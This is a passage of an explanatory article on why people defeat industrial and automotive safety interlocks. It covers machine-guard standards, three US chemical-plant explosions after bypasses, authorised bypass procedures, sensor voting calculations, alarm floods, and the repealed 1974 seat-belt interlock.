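The control system can also check for implausible signals. As ISO points out, the signal from a defeated interlock stops changing. If an operator has to open the door to load each part, and the control system has counted 20 finished parts without a door opening, somebody has probably defeated the switch. Where people open the door less often, the system can require them to open and close it at intervals as a test. Designers can also add a second position detector, so that a person has to make both give consistent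 false signals.

These checks can create a new motive to defeat the interlock. A second detector can cause a nuisance trip when something harmless, such as a slammed door, makes its reading differ from the first detector's. Compulsory door tests interrupt production. A designer who adds such checks should therefore recheck the ratings in the incentive matrix.

Some of these measures may still be worth using when the matrix shows no motive. Otto warns that machines last 20 years or more, and that even a very small obstruction may lead somebody to defeat a safeguard in that time. A highly coded switch is a precaution against a motive the designer has missed, and it does not get in the way of ordinary work.

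### The legal duty in Europe

The European Union's Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC, addresses both the motive for defeating safeguards and the means of doing so. It requires manufacturers to make guards and protective devices that are difficult to defeat, obstruct the view of the work as little as possible, and allow people to fit tools and do maintenance, if possible without removing a guard or disabling a protective device. Haghighi notes that the directive also sets conditions for running a machine with a guard open. The EU has adopted Regulation 2023/1230 to replace the directive from January 2027.

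ISO 14119 is voluntary, but following it has legal advantages. Dyson (2015) reported in *Machinery interlock standard changes* that the 2013 edition had become a harmonised standard under the directive. The law presumes that a machine built to a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. A manufacturer who chooses another solution has to show that it is adequate. The European version of the 2024 edition came out in 2025 with identical content, and Britain adopted a European amendment to it on 30 June 2026.

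Other countries divide the responsibility differently. In Canada, as Tomei understands the law, the employer is responsible for a machine's safety and has to secure it through the purchase contract, so a buyer who doesn't think to ask for a setup mode may not get one.

### The Quebec review and assessment tool

The incentive matrix is meant for designers, but employers can't redesign most of the machines they already own. So Haghighi and two colleagues in Quebec developed a version for safety practitioners in factories. They began with a literature review that collected 72 incentives to defeat safeguards from 24 sources and 82 proposed remedies from 26.

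The most common incentive, with 13 mentions, was that workers had to remove the safeguard for tasks such as adjustment or maintenance. A blocked view had 11 mentions, and unreliable safeguards, including those that caused false alarms and nuisance trips, had seven. In one brick factory, somebody disabled a light beam meant to detect people after dust kept interrupting it. Only 12 of the 72 incentives concerned individual behaviour, and only four of the 82 remedies targeted individuals.

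These counts show how often researchers mention a motive, which may differ from how often workers have it. Several sources also draw on the same German study, so the review counts some of that study's findings more than once. The review is more useful as a list of things to check than as a ranking of causes.

To use the tool, a practitioner lists the activities on a machine and records whether workers have already defeated each safeguard, might do so, or have no reason to. The practitioner then marks each of the 72 incentives as having no effect, a slight effect or a significant effect. A safeguard that workers have already defeated is rated "high" if at least half of the incentives identified have a significant effect, and "significant" otherwise. An intact safeguard is rated "moderate" if workers have some incentive to defeat it, and "low" if they have none.

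The researchers call this rating the probability that workers will defeat the safeguard, but it depends heavily on whether they already have. An intact safeguard can never score above "moderate", however strong the incentives. An additional incentive can also lower the rating. If a practitioner identifies four incentives to defeat an already defeated safeguard and considers two of them significant, the safeguard gets the top rating, "high". If the practitioner then notices a fifth, slight incentive, the rating falls to "significant", although there is now more reason to defeat the safeguard.

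The researchers first applied the tool to five accident reports. In one, a textile worker had wedged a sewing needle into the start button of a knitting machine to keep it running with its guards open, and the machine's moving parts crushed the worker to death. The company's president knew about the practice and had not stopped it. The researchers identified ten incentives in the report and considered six significant, which gave a "high" rating. Because somebody had defeated a safeguard in all five accidents, the reports could not be used to test whether the tool distinguishes such cases from those in which nobody would defeat one.

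They then tried it in four Quebec plants, where five safety practitioners applied it to 18 machines and 37 activities. Workers had defeated safeguards in 20 of the activities. According to the practitioners, defeat made the work more convenient in 18 of these 20, and in 17 the workers had to remove the safeguard to do the task because no suitable operating mode existed. Ease of defeat was a factor in only 11. This agrees with the German finding that many machines lack a safe way to do necessary work. But the plants chose machines on which they knew workers defeated safeguards, so the 20 out of 37 doesn't show how common defeat is in general.

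The individual ratings that Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah published did little to distinguish the cases. A bath of molten lead with 31 incentives and a coating machine with two were both rated "significant". The lists of incentives are probably more useful to a factory than the ratings, since they show what needs to change.

Haghighi reports 82% satisfaction with the tool, which corresponds to 18 "yes" answers out of the 22 clear answers that the four companies gave to questions such as whether it was easy to use. One company did not think the tool was suitable for estimating the probability of defeat. The researchers suggested remedies, including special operating modes and locked boxes for keys, but did not return to check whether the plants had adopted them or whether workers defeated fewer safeguards afterwards.

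### Whether the standard reduces defeat

No controlled study appears to have tested whether ISO 14119 reduces defeat. The survey evidence on motives makes it plausible that a setup mode would help, but it can't show how many operators would use the mode, or how many would keep defeating the interlock out of habit or to save a little more time.

A CE mark, with which a manufacturer declares that a machine meets European law, does not rule out defeat. Citing the German study of 2006, Haghighi writes in one chapter that half of the defeated machines had a CE mark, and in another chapter that half of the machines with a CE mark had been defeated. Only the first can be right, because the German sample contained no intact machines. The figure therefore can't show whether the mark makes defeat less likely, and it predates the amendment of 2007, so it doesn't show that European rules have failed.

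Most respondents to the later German survey believed defeat had become rarer over the previous decade. Even if they were right, stricter managers or greater automation could explain the decline. The standard's influence would also be slow to appear. If a factory replaces one machine in 20 each year, about half its machines will predate a standard published ten years ago.

A manufacturer could test the main idea directly by adding a setup mode to a random half of a batch of otherwise identical machines. The control systems could record how often people used the mode and how often the door signals became implausible, and inspectors could check for defeats that the signals did not reveal. The results would show whether removing a motive reduces defeat or whether operators find other reasons to defeat the interlocks.

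## Chemical plants: explosions after bypasses, and the rules that followed

In a chemical plant, the danger is often a pressure, temperature or gas concentration inside a closed vessel, which workers can detect only through instruments. Someone who defeats the door switch on a lathe, by contrast, can usually see the moving parts. When an interlock blocks a step in the plant, workers must judge whether the process is dangerous or the equipment is faulty. If they wrongly blame the equipment and bypass the interlock, an explosion can kill people elsewhere in the plant.

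Chemical plants also have legitimate reasons to suspend an interlock, for example while a technician replaces a sensor. Engineers have therefore developed detailed rules for authorised bypasses, and ways of arranging sensors to cause fewer needless stops. Three American accidents show what can happen without these measures.

### Formosa Plastics, Illiopolis, 2004

Formosa Plastics made PVC, a common plastic, in Illiopolis, Illinois, by heating vinyl chloride under pressure in large reactors. When a batch was finished, an operator on the lower floor emptied the reactor by opening a valve at the bottom. Opening the valve during the reaction could fill the building with vinyl chloride, a highly flammable gas, so an interlock held the valve shut whenever the pressure was above 10 pounds per square inch.

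*Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007), an accident report by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, explains why the plant had a bypass. The previous owner, Borden Chemical, had written an emergency procedure for reactions getting out of control. Operators were to connect the reactor to an empty one, which would lower the pressure and avoid a release that the company would have to report. This meant opening the bottom valve at high pressure, which the interlock prevented. Borden therefore added quick-connect fittings, so that an operator could unplug the valve from its controls and open it with an emergency air hose. A supervisor had to authorise this, but could do so verbally, without being present. Anyone could reach the hose, and no signal showed that someone had used it.

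On 23 April 2004, an operator was cleaning reactor D306. He probably went downstairs to drain the cleaning water and walked by mistake to D310, which stood in the same position in another group of four reactors. D310 was mid-reaction, at about 70 psi, so its valve would not open. The lower floor had no pressure reading and operators did not normally carry radios, so he would have had to climb the stairs to check. He seems to have assumed that the valve was faulty, and he connected the emergency hose without asking permission. He died in the accident, so investigators inferred all this from the valve and hose positions and from interviews with survivors.

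About 15,000 pounds (seven tonnes) of vinyl chloride escaped. The shift supervisor and several operators tried to stop the release instead of evacuating, and the gas exploded within about five minutes. Five workers died and three were seriously injured. The authorities evacuated about 150 residents, and three years later the plant was still in ruins.

The interlock had worked correctly, but to someone who believed he was at D306 it would have looked like a nuisance trip. He also had little chance of getting a quick second opinion. Borden had employed a group leader in each area who knew when a bypass was safe. Formosa abolished these posts when it bought the plant in 2002, leaving one shift supervisor to cover the whole site.

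There had been several warnings. In 1992, a hazard review recommended that a supervisor witness every bypass and that Borden replace the hose with a system that needed a supervisor's key, but Borden did neither. A 1999 review found that emptying a running reactor could cause a fire, but concluded that the interlock, written procedures and training were sufficient protection. In June 2003, an operator at Formosa's plant in Baton Rouge drained the wrong reactor. Managers at Illiopolis took no action because Baton Rouge had no interlock on its valves and they thought the two plants were too different to compare.

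Then, in February 2004, an operator at Illiopolis itself used the emergency hose without permission, emptying a running reactor into another tank. Managers retrained the operators and set 1 April as the deadline for a bypass that nobody could use without authorisation. They met several times but could not agree on a design. The explosion happened three weeks after the deadline.

### Sterigenics, Ontario, 2004

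Sterigenics sterilises medical products, such as syringes and catheters, with ethylene oxide, a toxic gas that can burn at any concentration above 2.6%. At its plant in Ontario, California, a computer controlled each cycle. It filled a sealed chamber with gas to a concentration of about 40%, waited, and pumped out about 60% of the gas. To remove more of it, the computer then flushed the chamber several times with nitrogen or air, a step called gas washing. Finally, an operator opened the door about six inches, which also opened a vent at the back. The vent carried the remaining traces of gas to a pollution-control device with an open flame.

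The computer enforced the order of these steps, and interlocks based partly on chamber pressure kept the door shut. Anyone with a manager's password could override them. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Sterigenics* (2006), the plant had no instrument to check whether the gas in a chamber was explosive.

On 19 August 2004, two maintenance technicians were investigating why one chamber had failed to inject gas. They tested it with 125 pounds of gas and no products inside, and found nothing wrong. They were keen to get the chamber back into production, so they asked the maintenance supervisor if they could skip the gas washes. All three believed that the washes only removed gas the products had absorbed, and so were unnecessary in an empty chamber. The supervisor agreed and gave one technician the password.

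About 50 pounds of gas were still in the chamber. When the technician opened the door, the vent carried some of it to the flame, and the fire flashed back through the duct. The explosion blew off both chamber doors, each weighing about two tonnes, and threw one of them 75 feet. Broken glass from the control-room windows slightly injured four employees. Three to seven people normally worked around the chambers, but nobody was there at the time. The damage disrupted operations for nine months.

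Unlike the operator at Illiopolis, these technicians asked first, and the supervisor they asked had been given the password for his job. But he understood the process no better than they did. Of the ten employees investigators interviewed, only managers and senior engineers knew that an empty chamber also needed washing. A 1997 training session had explained that the first evacuation left 40% of the gas behind, but the supervisor joined the company later.

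About ten explosions occurred at ethylene oxide plants between 1994 and 1998. One was in 1997 at a plant in Vernon, Los Angeles, which had the same owner as the Ontario plant at the time. An operator there opened the wrong chamber in the middle of a cycle. The owner's investigation called for gas monitoring and better interlocks at all its plants, but officials thought the same accident could not happen at Ontario because its chambers were automated. In a federal safety alert, the CDC, the American public health agency, told workers to measure the gas before opening the vents and to get management's approval before changing interlocks. At Ontario, getting management's approval would have done little unless workers also measured the gas.

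Sterigenics managers said that no accurate and safe gas monitor existed. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found one on the market, and learned that Sterigenics already used its own monitor on some other sterilisers. In the plant's first hazard review, in 1993, the reviewers had considered what would happen if the door opened with gas in the chamber. They recorded "no effect", reasoning that the automatic controls would prevent harm.

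### Bayer CropScience, Institute, 2008

Bayer CropScience made the insecticide methomyl at Institute, West Virginia. The process left a waste liquid that still contained methomyl. Workers broke down the methomyl in a heated vessel called the residue treater, then burned the liquid as boiler fuel. Methomyl gives off heat as it decomposes. This was safe if the waste flowed slowly into a large volume of hot, circulating solvent, because the methomyl decomposed as it arrived and the solvent absorbed the heat. In a cold vessel, methomyl could build up and then decompose all at once. Interlocks therefore kept the feed valve closed until the solvent was hot enough and circulating.

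The solvent was supposed to reach 135 °C, but operators told investigators that the heater could heat it only to about 130 °C, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011). Some had become used to bypassing the temperature interlock when the solvent was five or ten degrees too cool. They let in some waste, and the heat from its decomposition raised the temperature the rest of the way. Bypassing a safety interlock was supposed to require a password that operators did not have, but supervisors commonly left their accounts logged in so that operators could bypass safeguards that were troublesome during startup.

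In August 2008, Bayer was restarting the unit after replacing the vessel and the control system. Stocks of methomyl were low, many operators were working 60 to 70 hours a week, and several pieces of equipment did not work properly. Nobody filled the residue treater with hot solvent before waste was added. The operators bypassed the temperature interlock, as some were used to doing, and the programmers of the new control system had left the circulation interlock bypassed. At about 4 a.m. on 28 August, an operator began feeding waste into the nearly empty vessel.

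Because of faults earlier in the process, the waste contained up to 40% methomyl instead of the usual 22%. Laboratory results had already shown a problem, but staff did not review them, and nobody took the required samples from the treater. That evening the contents began to decompose uncontrollably. At 10:33 p.m. the treater exploded, killing two workers whom the control room had sent to check for a blocked vent. Another eight people received treatment for possible exposure to toxic chemicals, and officials advised more than 40,000 residents to stay indoors for over three hours.

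Operators usually bypassed the interlock because the liquid was a few degrees too cold, but the bypass disabled it however cold the liquid was. When they started the circulation pump that evening, the liquid was about 70 degrees below the required temperature. If they had been able to set the interlock a few degrees lower, after engineers had checked that this was safe, they could have started the process when the liquid was slightly too cold, and the interlock would still have stopped them that evening.

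The team that did Bayer's 2005 hazard review assumed that the interlocks would always be working. They noticed that operators could make unauthorised changes to the old control system but recommended nothing to prevent this. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board later advised Bayer to check such assumptions and examine the risk of intentional bypassing in every hazard review. It also found that Bayer, like Formosa, had removed a layer of supervisors, which left operators with fewer experienced people to consult.

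These accidents don't show how dangerous an average bypass is, because accident investigators rarely see the plants where nothing goes wrong. Operators at Bayer had bypassed the same interlock on earlier startups without an explosion, which probably made the practice seem safer than it was.

### How an authorised bypass works

IEC 61511 is the international standard for the sensors, control logic and valves that shut down a dangerous process. Its first edition appeared in 2003, and the United States adopted a version in 2004, so the basic rules existed before Bayer's accident. The American version, as the U.S. Chemical Safety Board quotes it, requires key locks or passwords on bypass switches. The second edition of IEC 61511, from 2016, covers managing bypasses more fully.

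Suppose a technician has to replace a faulty pressure sensor on a running reactor. Disconnecting it would trip the interlock and stop the reactor. Before anyone bypasses the interlock, someone who understands the process has to work out what it protects against and whether the plant can run safely without it for a while. If it can, they also have to decide what precautions will replace the interlock. For instance, an operator might watch a second pressure gauge continuously and shut the reactor down by hand if the pressure reaches a stated limit.

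An authorised person then approves the bypass for a limited time, say four hours, and logs it with the reason. The control room display shows that the interlock is off, so that the next shift doesn't rely on it. When the technician has finished, someone removes the bypass, tests that the interlock works and closes the log entry. If the work takes longer than four hours, the operators have to stop the reactor or have the risk reassessed and get a new approval.

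Formosa required permission to use the bypass but had no means of enforcing the rule, and the hose was within everyone's reach. If the hose had been kept in a locked cabinet and the supervisor had held the key, the operator would have had to speak to the supervisor, who might have asked which reactor he was standing at. Nothing showed the operators upstairs that the bypass was in use, either. They saw the pressure falling and probably thought a valve had failed, when someone had opened it with the hose.

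At Sterigenics, the supervisor approved the bypass without an analysis, and nobody took a substitute precaution, such as measuring the gas before opening the door. A time limit on the bypass would not have helped, because skipping the washes took only a moment and the technicians could not undo it once the gas had reached the flame.

In practice, Bayer's operators needed no permission to bypass interlocks, because supervisors had left their accounts open. Nobody took the substitute precaution of sampling the liquid. The programmers had bypassed the circulation interlock, and no one switched it back on before the startup. The operators started feeding waste even though the new control system displayed the state of every safety interlock in a colour-coded table.

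After the Illiopolis explosion, Formosa's three other American plants adopted similar rules. A manager has to sign a written permit that names alternative safeguards, and staff have to reassess the bypass every 24 hours. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board thinks such a policy, combined with physical control of the air hoses, would probably have prevented the accident. The physical control seems essential, because an operator who skips a verbal request could also skip a written one.

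Even locks depend on how people use them. At Formosa's plant in Delaware City, each reactor's bottom valve had two locks, and the cleaning operator and the control-room operator each held a key. In May 2005, the control-room operator handed over the second key. The rules required this because someone always had to stay in the control room. The cleaning operator went to the wrong reactor, opened both locks and emptied the reactor, releasing about 2,500 pounds of vinyl chloride. The second key was meant to add a second person's judgement, but the control-room operator never saw the valve.

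A strict procedure can also give operators a reason to avoid it. If the only person who can sign a permit is across the plant, an operator with a stuck valve loses time by asking. That delay is a reason to have someone available to approve bypasses quickly, as Borden's group leaders had been. It is a weaker reason to let operators approve their own, since the operator at Illiopolis was sure he had the facts right but was mistaken.

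Permits are also a poor solution for a bypass that staff need at every startup. At Bayer, that need suggested that the heater was too small or the temperature limit was unsuitable, and engineers could have corrected either one. Machine tool makers handle a similar problem by building in a setup mode.

### Nuisance trips and sensor voting

A needless shutdown at a chemical plant interrupts production and also adds risk. Workers then have to restart the process, often under unusual conditions and with some safeguards not yet in operation. Needless shutdowns also make it harder to recognise the ones that respond to a real hazard.

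During the restart at Bayer, the centrifuges that separated methomyl crystals from the solvent kept stopping. Some of these stops were nuisance trips, caused by a faulty relay whenever operators tried to run both centrifuges at once. Others happened because the liquid level was too high, which was a real warning that the methomyl was still dissolved instead of crystallising. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the operators thought the two problems were connected. They bypassed the high-level interlock and ran the centrifuges by hand, while the dissolved methomyl passed on towards the residue treater.

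Better relays would have prevented the first kind of trip. When the unreliable part is a sensor, engineers can use voting, which means installing several sensors and stopping the process only when a set number of them detect danger. In a one-out-of-two arrangement, either sensor can stop the process. In two-out-of-two, both have to detect danger, and in two-out-of-three, any two are enough.

A simple calculation shows the effect. Let *D* be the rate at which a sensor fails dangerously, meaning that it can no longer detect a real danger, and *T* the time between the tests that reveal such failures. Let *S* be the rate at which a sensor gives a false danger signal, and *R* the time it takes to notice the fault and repair the sensor. The formulas are approximations that assume sensors fail rarely and independently of each other. They leave out the control logic and the shutdown valve, which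 can also fail.

The chance that a single sensor has failed dangerously grows from zero just after a test to about *DT* just before the next one, so the average is *DT*/2. One-out-of-two voting loses protection only when both sensors have failed. The chance of this at time *t* after a test is (*Dt*)², which averages *D*²*T*²/3. Two-out-of-two voting loses protection when either sensor has failed, so the average is twice that of a single sensor, or *DT*. Two-out-of-three voting loses protection when any two sensors have failed. There are three possible pairs, so the average is three times the one-out-of-two average, or *D*²*T*².

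The order is reversed for nuisance trips. In a one-out-of-two arrangement, either sensor can cause one, so the rate is 2*S*. A two-out-of-two arrangement trips falsely only if one sensor gives a false signal, at a rate of 2*S*, and the other does too before anyone repairs the first, which has a probability of *SR*. The combined rate is therefore 2*S*²*R*. In a two-out-of-three arrangement, the first false signal comes at a rate of 3*S* and either of the other two sensors can give the second, so the rate is 6*S*²*R*.

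The worked values below assume that each sensor fails dangerously once in 50 years (*D* = 0.02 per year) and gives a false signal once in 10 years (*S* = 0.1 per year). Technicians test the sensors once a year (*T* = 1) and take just under four days (*R* = 0.01 years) to repair one that has given a false signal.

| Arrangement | Average failure probability | Worked value | Nuisance trips per year | Worked value |
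|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | *DT*/2 | 1 in 100 | *S* | One in 10 years |
| One out of two | *D*²*T*²/3 | 1 in 7,500 | 2*S* | One in 5 years |
| Two out of two | *DT* | 1 in 50 | 2*S*²*R* | One in 5,000 years |
| Two out of three | *D*²*T*² | 1 in 2,500 | 6*S*²*R* | One in about 1,700 years |

With two sensors, the engineer has to choose which error to reduce. One-out-of-two voting makes a missed danger 75 times less likely than with a single sensor but doubles the nuisance trips. Two-out-of-two voting nearly eliminates nuisance trips but doubles the chance of missing a danger. With a third sensor, two-out-of-three voting reduces both errors, making a missed danger 25 times less likely than with a single sensor and nuisance trips about 170 times less frequent.

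A third sensor also reduces the need for bypasses. If a technician has to take one of the three out of service, the control system can switch to a one-out-of-two arrangement, in which either remaining sensor can trip the reactor. The reactor stays protected, though a nuisance trip is somewhat more likely for the few hours until the third sensor is back.

### Failures that the sensors share

These large gains depend on the sensors failing independently, and real sensors often don't. Three pressure sensors on the same pipe will all give a wrong reading if the pipe is blocked. A technician who misunderstands the procedure may miscalibrate all three. Frost, vibration or a power fault can also affect them together.

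Engineers often allow for this by assuming that a fixed share of failures, called the beta factor, affects all the sensors at once. Voting is no help against these failures, so the group then behaves like a single sensor. If the share is 5%, shared causes add 5% of the single-sensor failure probability, or 0.0005, and 5% of the single-sensor nuisance-trip rate, or 0.005 per year. The results change considerably:

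| Arrangement | Average failure probability | Nuisance trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100 | One in 10 years |
| One out of two | About 1 in 1,600 | One in 5 years |
| Two out of two | About 1 in 50 | One in about 190 years |
| Two out of three | About 1 in 1,100 | One in about 180 years |

Two-out-of-three voting is still much better than a single sensor, but its advantage has fallen from 25 times to about 11 in detecting danger, and from about 170 times to 18 in avoiding nuisance trips. With a beta factor of 5%, no number of extra sensors can reduce either error by more than a factor of 20. Beyond that point, it is more useful to make the sensors less alike, for example by connecting them at different places, buying them from different makers and having different people calibrate them.

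Bypassing the whole interlock is also a shared cause of failure. If operators bypass the two-out-of-three arrangement for 1% of the year (just under four days), the average probability that it fails to respond to a danger rises from about 1 in 1,100 to about 1 in 90, which is slightly worse than one sensor that nobody bypasses. The true figure may be worse, because people tend to bypass interlocks during startups and faults, when danger is more likely.

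Such a bypass also undermines the calculations companies use to decide whether they have enough safeguards. In one common method, layer of protection analysis, engineers estimate how often an accident would begin and reduce that figure for each independent safeguard that could stop it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board argues that Formosa's interlock would probably not have qualified as one, because its bypass was easy to use, poorly controlled and impossible to trace. With the interlock left out, the analysis would have shown that the reactor needed another safeguard.

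Voting would not have prevented any of the three explosions. At Formosa and Bayer, the interlocks worked correctly, but people bypassed them. At Sterigenics, additional pressure sensors would all have given the same reading, and none would have measured the gas concentration.

### Alarm floods

An interlock acts automatically, but an alarm leaves the decision to the operator. Alarms can fail when there are too many of them. When one piece of equipment breaks down, the pressures, flows and temperatures around it change, and each change may set off its own alarm. Engineers call this an alarm flood. Before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes, according to HSE. That is one every 2.4 seconds, too fast for the operators to read them all, let alone work out which ones mattered.

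The American standard ISA-18.2 and its international counterpart, IEC 62682, set out how to prevent this. A signal should be an alarm only if the operator needs to respond to it, and the plant should document the response. Staff check each proposed alarm against this test and prioritize it by how serious the consequences would be and how quickly someone has to act. They then monitor how often alarms occur. As a guide, ISA-18.2 treats about one alarm every ten minutes as manageable for one operator, and ten or more in ten minutes as the start of a flood.

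A few faulty alarms often account for much of the total, so repairing them can reduce it quickly. Suppose an operator receives 600 alarms a day, and 400 of them come from five sensors whose readings hover around their limits. An engineer can stop these alarms from repeating by requiring the reading to move clearly back to normal before the alarm resets. That leaves 200 a day, or about one every seven minutes. The remaining alarms are easier to notice, and operators have less reason to dismiss them unread, as doctors often do with drug warnings.

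The standards also let operators "shelve" a troublesome alarm, which silences it for a limited time. The control system lists the shelved alarms and restores them when the time runs out, so shelving works much like an authorised bypass. An operator can also quiet a buzzer by putting tape over it, but the next shift may not know that the alarm has been muffled.

Some alarms are useful only at certain stages of a process. A low-flow alarm is useful while a pump should be running, but is a nuisance when someone has switched the pump off on purpose. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board has recommended that the oil and gas drilling industry develop guidance, based on ISA-18.2, for alarms that change with the operation under way. The same approach would suit a chemical plant during startup, when many readings are outside their normal range and operators most need to notice the few that are dangerous.

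## The 1974 American seat-belt interlock: a safeguard that Congress abolished

From August 1973, the American government required most new cars to have an interlock that stopped them from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Congress barred the requirement 14 months later. The interlock is better documented than the safeguards in factories and chemical plants, because it went into most new cars at once and observers could count at junctions who was wearing a belt.

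### How the interlock worked, and what set it off wrongly

Few Americans wore seat belts in the early 1970s. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for cars, preferred devices that needed no action from the driver, such as air bags, but these were not ready. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a review of belt technology, most carmakers met a 1972 rule with a flashing light and a buzzer instead. Drivers silenced the buzzer by leaving the belt buckled behind them or tying a knot in it so that it could not retract.

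The interlock blocked both tricks by requiring steps in a fixed order. After a sensor detected that someone had sat down, that person had to latch the belt or pull it more than four inches out of its reel before the starter would work. A belt buckled before the person sat down did not count. A buzzer sounded if anyone unfastened a belt during the journey.

The seat sensor could not distinguish passengers from objects. *FMVSS Interpretation* (Schneider, 1974), a letter from NHTSA to a congressman, answers a complaint about a firm selling a $4.98 device for overriding the interlock. In its sales letter, the firm reminded car owners that they had to buckle up a briefcase, a bowling ball or a bag of groceries before driving off. The interlock also stopped people who only wanted to warm up the engine or move the car in the driveway, when a belt would have given them little protection.

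Some interlocks broke. In a telephone survey of 2,226 drivers of 1974 cars, Westefeld and Phillips found that 19% had had a malfunction (*Safety Belt Interlock System*, 1975). Nine per cent said the car would not start even after they had fastened the belt. About half of those with a malfunction had never had it fixed.

NHTSA had done little testing beforehand. *Effectiveness of Safety Belt Warning and Interlock Systems* (Cohen and Brown, 1973) reports the main trial, in which rental cars in Fayetteville, North Carolina, were fitted with four systems in turn and hidden counters recorded how often drivers pulled out the belt. Drivers used a belt on 23% of trips with no warning system, on 51% and 49% with two kinds of reminder, and on 56% with the interlock. The difference between the interlock and the reminders was not statistically significant, and only 94 people drove with the interlock.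 If nobody had evaded it, recorded belt use should have been close to 100%, so either drivers were already getting round it or the counters were missing some belts. Nearly a third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car. These results appeared after the government had issued the standard.

### What happened to belt use

Westefeld and Phillips, who worked for a polling company under contract to NHTSA, sent observers to junctions in 19 cities. The observers looked into stationary cars, recorded whether the driver and front passenger wore belts, and noted the number plate so that state records could confirm the model year. Between February and October 1974 they made 29,751 confirmed observations in 1974 cars and 8,276 in 1973 cars, which had only the light and buzzer. *Safety Belt Interlock System Usage Survey* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1976)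 extends the count to the summer of 1975.

| Month | 1974 cars, lap and shoulder belt | 1974 cars, any belt | 1973 cars, any belt | Gap in use of any belt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1974 | 64% | 76% | 27% | 49 points |
| October 1974 | 41% | 51% | 28% | 23 points |
| June 1975 | 35% | 43% | 20% | 23 points |

In November 1974, 16% of people in cars from 1966 to 1971, most of which had no reminder, were wearing a belt. Another study, by Leon Robertson, gave similar results for the interlock. The Transportation Research Board reports that his observers, at 138 sites in and around six cities, found 59% of drivers belted in 1974 cars and 28% in 1973 cars. Robertson found almost no benefit from the earlier reminder. Among drivers of 1972 cars, 25% wore belts if the car had the reminder and 23% if it did not.

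Comparing shoulder-belt use in 1973 and 1974 cars overstates the interlock's effect because the cars also had different belts. The 1974 cars had the one-piece belt that is now standard, while the 1973 cars had a separate shoulder belt that most people never attached. Between February and October 1974, only 3 to 6% of people in 1973 cars wore both the lap and shoulder belts. In the Fayetteville trial, 65% of drivers who had the one-piece belt and a reminder, but no interlock, said they wore the shoulder part on most trips, compared with fewer than 10% of those with the separate belt. Use of any belt is a fairer measure, and by that measure the interlock's advantage fell by more than half in eight months and then held steady until June 1975.

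The 1974 models' lead in belt use kept shrinking. Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, reported a later NHTSA survey in which 29.2% of people driving 1974 models wore belts, compared with 21.1% in 1976 models. The older cars were still ahead, although belt use was usually higher in newer cars, but by only eight points.

### How owners disabled it

In the telephone survey, 33% of drivers said that someone had defeated the interlock in their car, usually by unplugging the seat sensor. Another 13% left it connected but got around it on some or most trips, for example by buckling the belt behind their back. The remaining 54% did neither. Among people who had owned the car for up to six months, 30% reported a defeated interlock, compared with 40% of those who had owned it for 15 to 18 months. The figure was 43% among people who drove at least 20,000 miles a year and 28% among those who drove less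 than 10,000. The people who drove the most encountered the interlock most often and were also the most exposed to crashes.

Twenty-three percent of drivers said they would like to defeat the interlock, and nearly nine in ten of these said they hadn't done so because they had never got around to it.

Among the drivers who had defeated or fooled the interlock, about a quarter gave inconvenience as a reason, a quarter physical discomfort, and a quarter short trips. About 13% wanted to start the engine for some other purpose. Only 11% said they were opposed on principle. These answers are a little like those of the German machine operators, but the drivers' complaints were often more about the belt than the interlock. Nearly half of all the drivers found the shoulder belt uncomfortable, and one in ten said it rubbed their neck or face. In the later survey, among people with neutral views on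 belts, 42% of those who found the lap belt comfortable usually wore a belt, compared with 16% of those who didn't find it comfortable. People who never wear a belt may call it uncomfortable as an excuse, so some of this difference probably isn't due to comfort.

The law did almost nothing to stop owners from disconnecting the interlock. Schneider explained that NHTSA's authority over a car ended when a customer bought it. The agency could forbid a dealer to disconnect the interlock as part of the sale, but it could not act against anything the owner arranged afterwards, and could only call the sale of override devices "reprehensible". The conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly writes in *auto seat belts* that her dealer was not allowed to disconnect the interlock in her new car. Her teenage sons did it instead, after hearing her complain for two weeks about having to buckle up to take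 the car out of the garage.

### The repeal of October 1974

Drivers also wrote to Congress. Time's *A No to Belts and Bags* reported that the volume and vehemence of their letters had impressed members of the House of Representatives, who voted 339 to 49 to end the interlock requirement. Few members seemed to realise that the same amendment would make it harder for the government to require air bags.

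The final law prohibited NHTSA from requiring interlocks or accepting them as a way of meeting its crash-protection standard. The same ban covered any buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds after the driver turned the key. In the White House's *Statement by the President* (1974), Gerald Ford said the interlock had a "laudable goal" but was "intensely unpopular". He urged everyone to buckle up, but said that forcing them to do so was an unacceptable intrusion by government.

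President Ford's officials knew that the repeal would sacrifice some safety. The White House's *Enrolled Bill S. 355 Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* (1974), a file his advisers prepared before he signed, contains a letter from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. The board disliked the section on belts and wrote of a "loss of safety benefit", but accepted it for the sake of the rest of the bill. Another section banned dealers and garages from disabling safety equipment in used cars, but exempted interlocks and belt buzzers. Dealers seem to have become more willing to help owners defeat the system. Among men with 1974 cars, 3% said that a dealer or salesman had defeated it, compared with 12% of men with 1975 cars.

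Congress loosened the law in 2012. The current U.S. Code section, *Nonuse of safety belts*, still bars NHTSA from requiring an interlock, but NHTSA may now accept one as a way to meet a safety standard. The 2012 act also removed the eight-second limit on buzzers and the exception that had let dealers and garages disable these devices.

### Reminders, and interlocks that let the engine start

After the repeal, NHTSA required a light and a buzzer that each lasted four to eight seconds. The statute had limited only the buzzer, so NHTSA could have kept a light that stayed on. The Transportation Research Board found no empirical justification for this short reminder, and describes a test at Phoenix airport in which it had no detectable effect on belt use. In rental cars with the short reminder, 13.1% of people wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% in cars with no reminder.

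For a short time, however, manufacturers had also sold 1975 cars in which they had disconnected only the link to the starter. These cars kept the sequence logic, and the light and buzzer stayed on until the driver buckled up. In December 1975, Westefeld and Phillips asked owners of 1975 cars which system their car had come with and what they did about it:

| System when delivered | Usually wear a belt | Defeated it | Fooled it |
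|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous light and buzzer | 70% | 20% | 16% |
| Interlock | 50% | 36% | 12% |
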